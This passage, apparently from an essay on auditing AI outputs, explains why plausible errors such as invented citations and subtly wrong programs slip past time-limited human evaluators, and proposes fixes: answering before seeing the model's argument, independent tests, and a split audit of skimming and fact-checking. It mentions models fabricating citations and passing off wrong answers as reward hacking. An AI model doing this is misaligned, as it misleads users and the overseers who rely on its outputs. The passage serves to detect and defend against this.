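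Plausible errors are different because nothing in the text shows that they are wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* explains that an answer with invented citations looks the same as a properly sourced one until someone checks, and checking takes a lot of work. The silicone watch case in the sales pitch is the same kind of error, and better judgement of prose doesn't help catch either.

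Asking readers to work harder within the same three minutes is unlikely to be enough. For questions about a passage, an organiser could give readers time to answer from the passage themselves before showing them the model's argument. This would take longer but would stop a persuasive argument from shaping their first impression. For programs, the organiser could use tests that other people have written without a time limit. The problems in Wen and colleagues' study had 34 such tests on average, while evaluators let wrong programs through after three to five of their own. (Nobody in that study tried the first of these changes, so its benefit is a guess.)

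An audit therefore needs two kinds of reading, with time set aside for each. In ten hours, one person could spend five hours reading 300 replies for a minute each, looking for tics and padding, and five hours checking the facts in 20 replies for 15 minutes each. A random sample of 20 would probably not include a rare invented fact, so the reader should also use the quick reading to pick out replies with figures, quotations or citations for fact-checking.
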